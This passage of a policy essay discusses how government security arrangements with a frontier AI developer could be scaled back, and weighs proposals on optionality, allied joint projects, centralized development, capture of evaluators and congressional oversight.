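The security annex has lapsed by month 18 and neither side renews it, so the relationship returns to monitoring. The command's network officials delete the model, and X probably has to destroy the servers' disks because they held classified data. X keeps its 40-person limit and a few clearances for threat briefings. CAISI still tests each new model, as it did in month 1.

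The government spends about $40 million over the 18 months, including $36 million on acceleration and $2.25 million on monitoring. X also spends about $23 million on security.

### Why stepping down is harder

Officials can point to a theft attempt when they impose a measure, but they can't prove that another attempt won't come. An official who has to show that a threat is over before lifting a measure will therefore usually keep it in place. Fear of blame also discourages officials from lifting measures, as it does with patent secrecy orders. If a measure has an end date, whoever wants to continue it has to justify doing so.

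The government's dependence on the developer also grows. The Pentagon needed up to six months to replace Anthropic's Claude, even while it was calling the company a security risk. The developer can become just as dependent on the arrangement. X might lobby to keep a priority rating or a clearance that its smaller competitors lack, and its cleared staff would have a personal interest in more classified work.

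Some changes can't be reversed. Officials who have read X's unredacted research data can't forget it, so they should read such data on X's premises where they can and take as few copies as possible.

Monitoring has the opposite problem, because it ends too easily. Biden's reporting order did not outlast his term, and either side can leave the CRADA on 30 days' notice. A developer and its officials could therefore step down past monitoring and end up with nothing. These terms would help with both problems:

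- Each measure has its own end date, so that a continuing need for one doesn't extend the others.
- The agreement that the parties return to stays in force throughout.
- The government sets aside the cost of deletion, disk destruction and final audits at the start.
- Any agency that uses the model files a plan for replacing it halfway through the term.
- CAISI announces every step up and step down within 30 days, leaving out classified reasons.
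- Confidentiality duties and use limits continue, and X keeps its logs for five years so that investigators can trace a theft discovered late.

Public notice may be the most contested of these, because a company returning to ordinary monitoring would first have to disclose that it had left, which might alarm customers. But secrecy would make it much harder for outsiders to ask why a temporary measure was still in place.

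### Keeping options open

Several larger proposals address how far up this ladder the government should plan to go. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, recommends that the government avoid heavy regulation now while building the ability to regulate well later. It calls for reporting rules, whistleblower protection, testing capacity, voluntary standards for securing weights, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. It argues for starting early because expertise and institutions take years to build, and the need for them may become obvious only when there is no time left. Winter and Bullock expect the main cost to fall on taxpayers, with a negligible burden on companies.

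The scenario supports much of this, since early clearances and a ready-made annex cost little and saved months. But "negligible" understates the cost of the mandatory testing that Winter and Bullock include among their options, and a reserve power can affect a company before anyone uses it. The threats against Anthropic showed that giving officials flexibility can leave a developer uncertain. Keeping options open is the best of the general approaches for the next few years, but only if officials publish when they would use each option and how that use would end.

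### A partnership with allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies eventually carry out the largest training runs in a joint project with companies. The partners would start with an agreement and a pilot, expand their investment depending on the pilot's results, absorb the remaining projects, and then seek agreements with adversaries. The main reason to join would be access to scarce AI chips. Belfield expects this project to be more legitimate, secure and peaceful than separate projects run by large companies or single states.

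The strongest argument is cost. Belfield estimates that a leading training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Few companies could afford that alone, and allied governments that shared the cost would have a say in the result.

Belfield assumes that growth in computing power will keep driving progress, and says the proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms changed that. METR's finding is some evidence of such a change, since METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the reason for Anthropic's acceleration. A partnership that controlled chips would still have a great deal of control, but it could miss a smaller developer whose AI systems had found better methods.

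The partnership would also be hard to leave after it had absorbed its competitors. The pilot is the natural place to stop, so the partners should decide before it starts which results would end it. The practical version for X is much smaller, with British and American testers examining the same model under parallel agreements. X would need to check the export rules before giving foreign officials any technical details.

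### One project with safeguards

A centralized project would put the most advanced development under direct government control. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether that is wise, but proposes ways to make it less dangerous. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block new training runs. Technical staff and leaders could each order an emergency pause. Staff who disagreed on safety could complain through a protected channel that required a resolution, and a representative would keep them anonymous.

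Several of these ideas would improve an ordinary agreement too. Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRITIC, the system US agencies use for urgent warnings. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. CAISI could create a similar channel for dangerous model behavior for the cost of employing some duty officers.

The project would be nearly impossible to undo. Rival companies would have lost their staff and chips to it, so ending it would not restore the earlier industry. Hastings-Woodhouse wants leaders to keep the option of abandoning a race if it proves unsafe, but the careers and budgets of the people with the power to do that would depend on continuing.

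### Power, capture and Congress

Marsh objects to a government-led race because it concentrates power. Leaders could claim that strategy required exclusive access to the best models, and that transparency would slow the country down. Defenders of centralization can fairly reply that company executives already hold such power with less accountability, but that supports outside checks on the companies more than moving all of the power to one place.

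Capture, in which overseers come to serve the companies they oversee, can happen under any of these designs, even without bribery. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, which is about the best an evaluator can do. CAISI's testers will get similar offers at several times their pay. A one-year ban on joining a company they had tested would help, though it would also discourage some good people from becoming testers.

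The scenario suggests that congressional oversight is the weakest check. Officials moved X through all three modes and back without a vote in Congress, which would have received only a copy of the 60-day extension. Each agreement was small enough for an agency to sign alone, but similar agreements with five or six developers could amount to a national policy that no legislator had approved.

A larger plan would make the problem worse. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading of the DPA might let the President monopolize computing resources and so effectively ban frontier training outside a government project. Others dispute that the President could do this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

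Marsh proposes a two-year Joint Select Committee on AGI with a specialist staff and the power to subpoena developers. Agencies could send it every agreement, including the classified parts, within a week of signing. The committee could not block an agreement, but before the first renewal was due, it could question the official who signed it.
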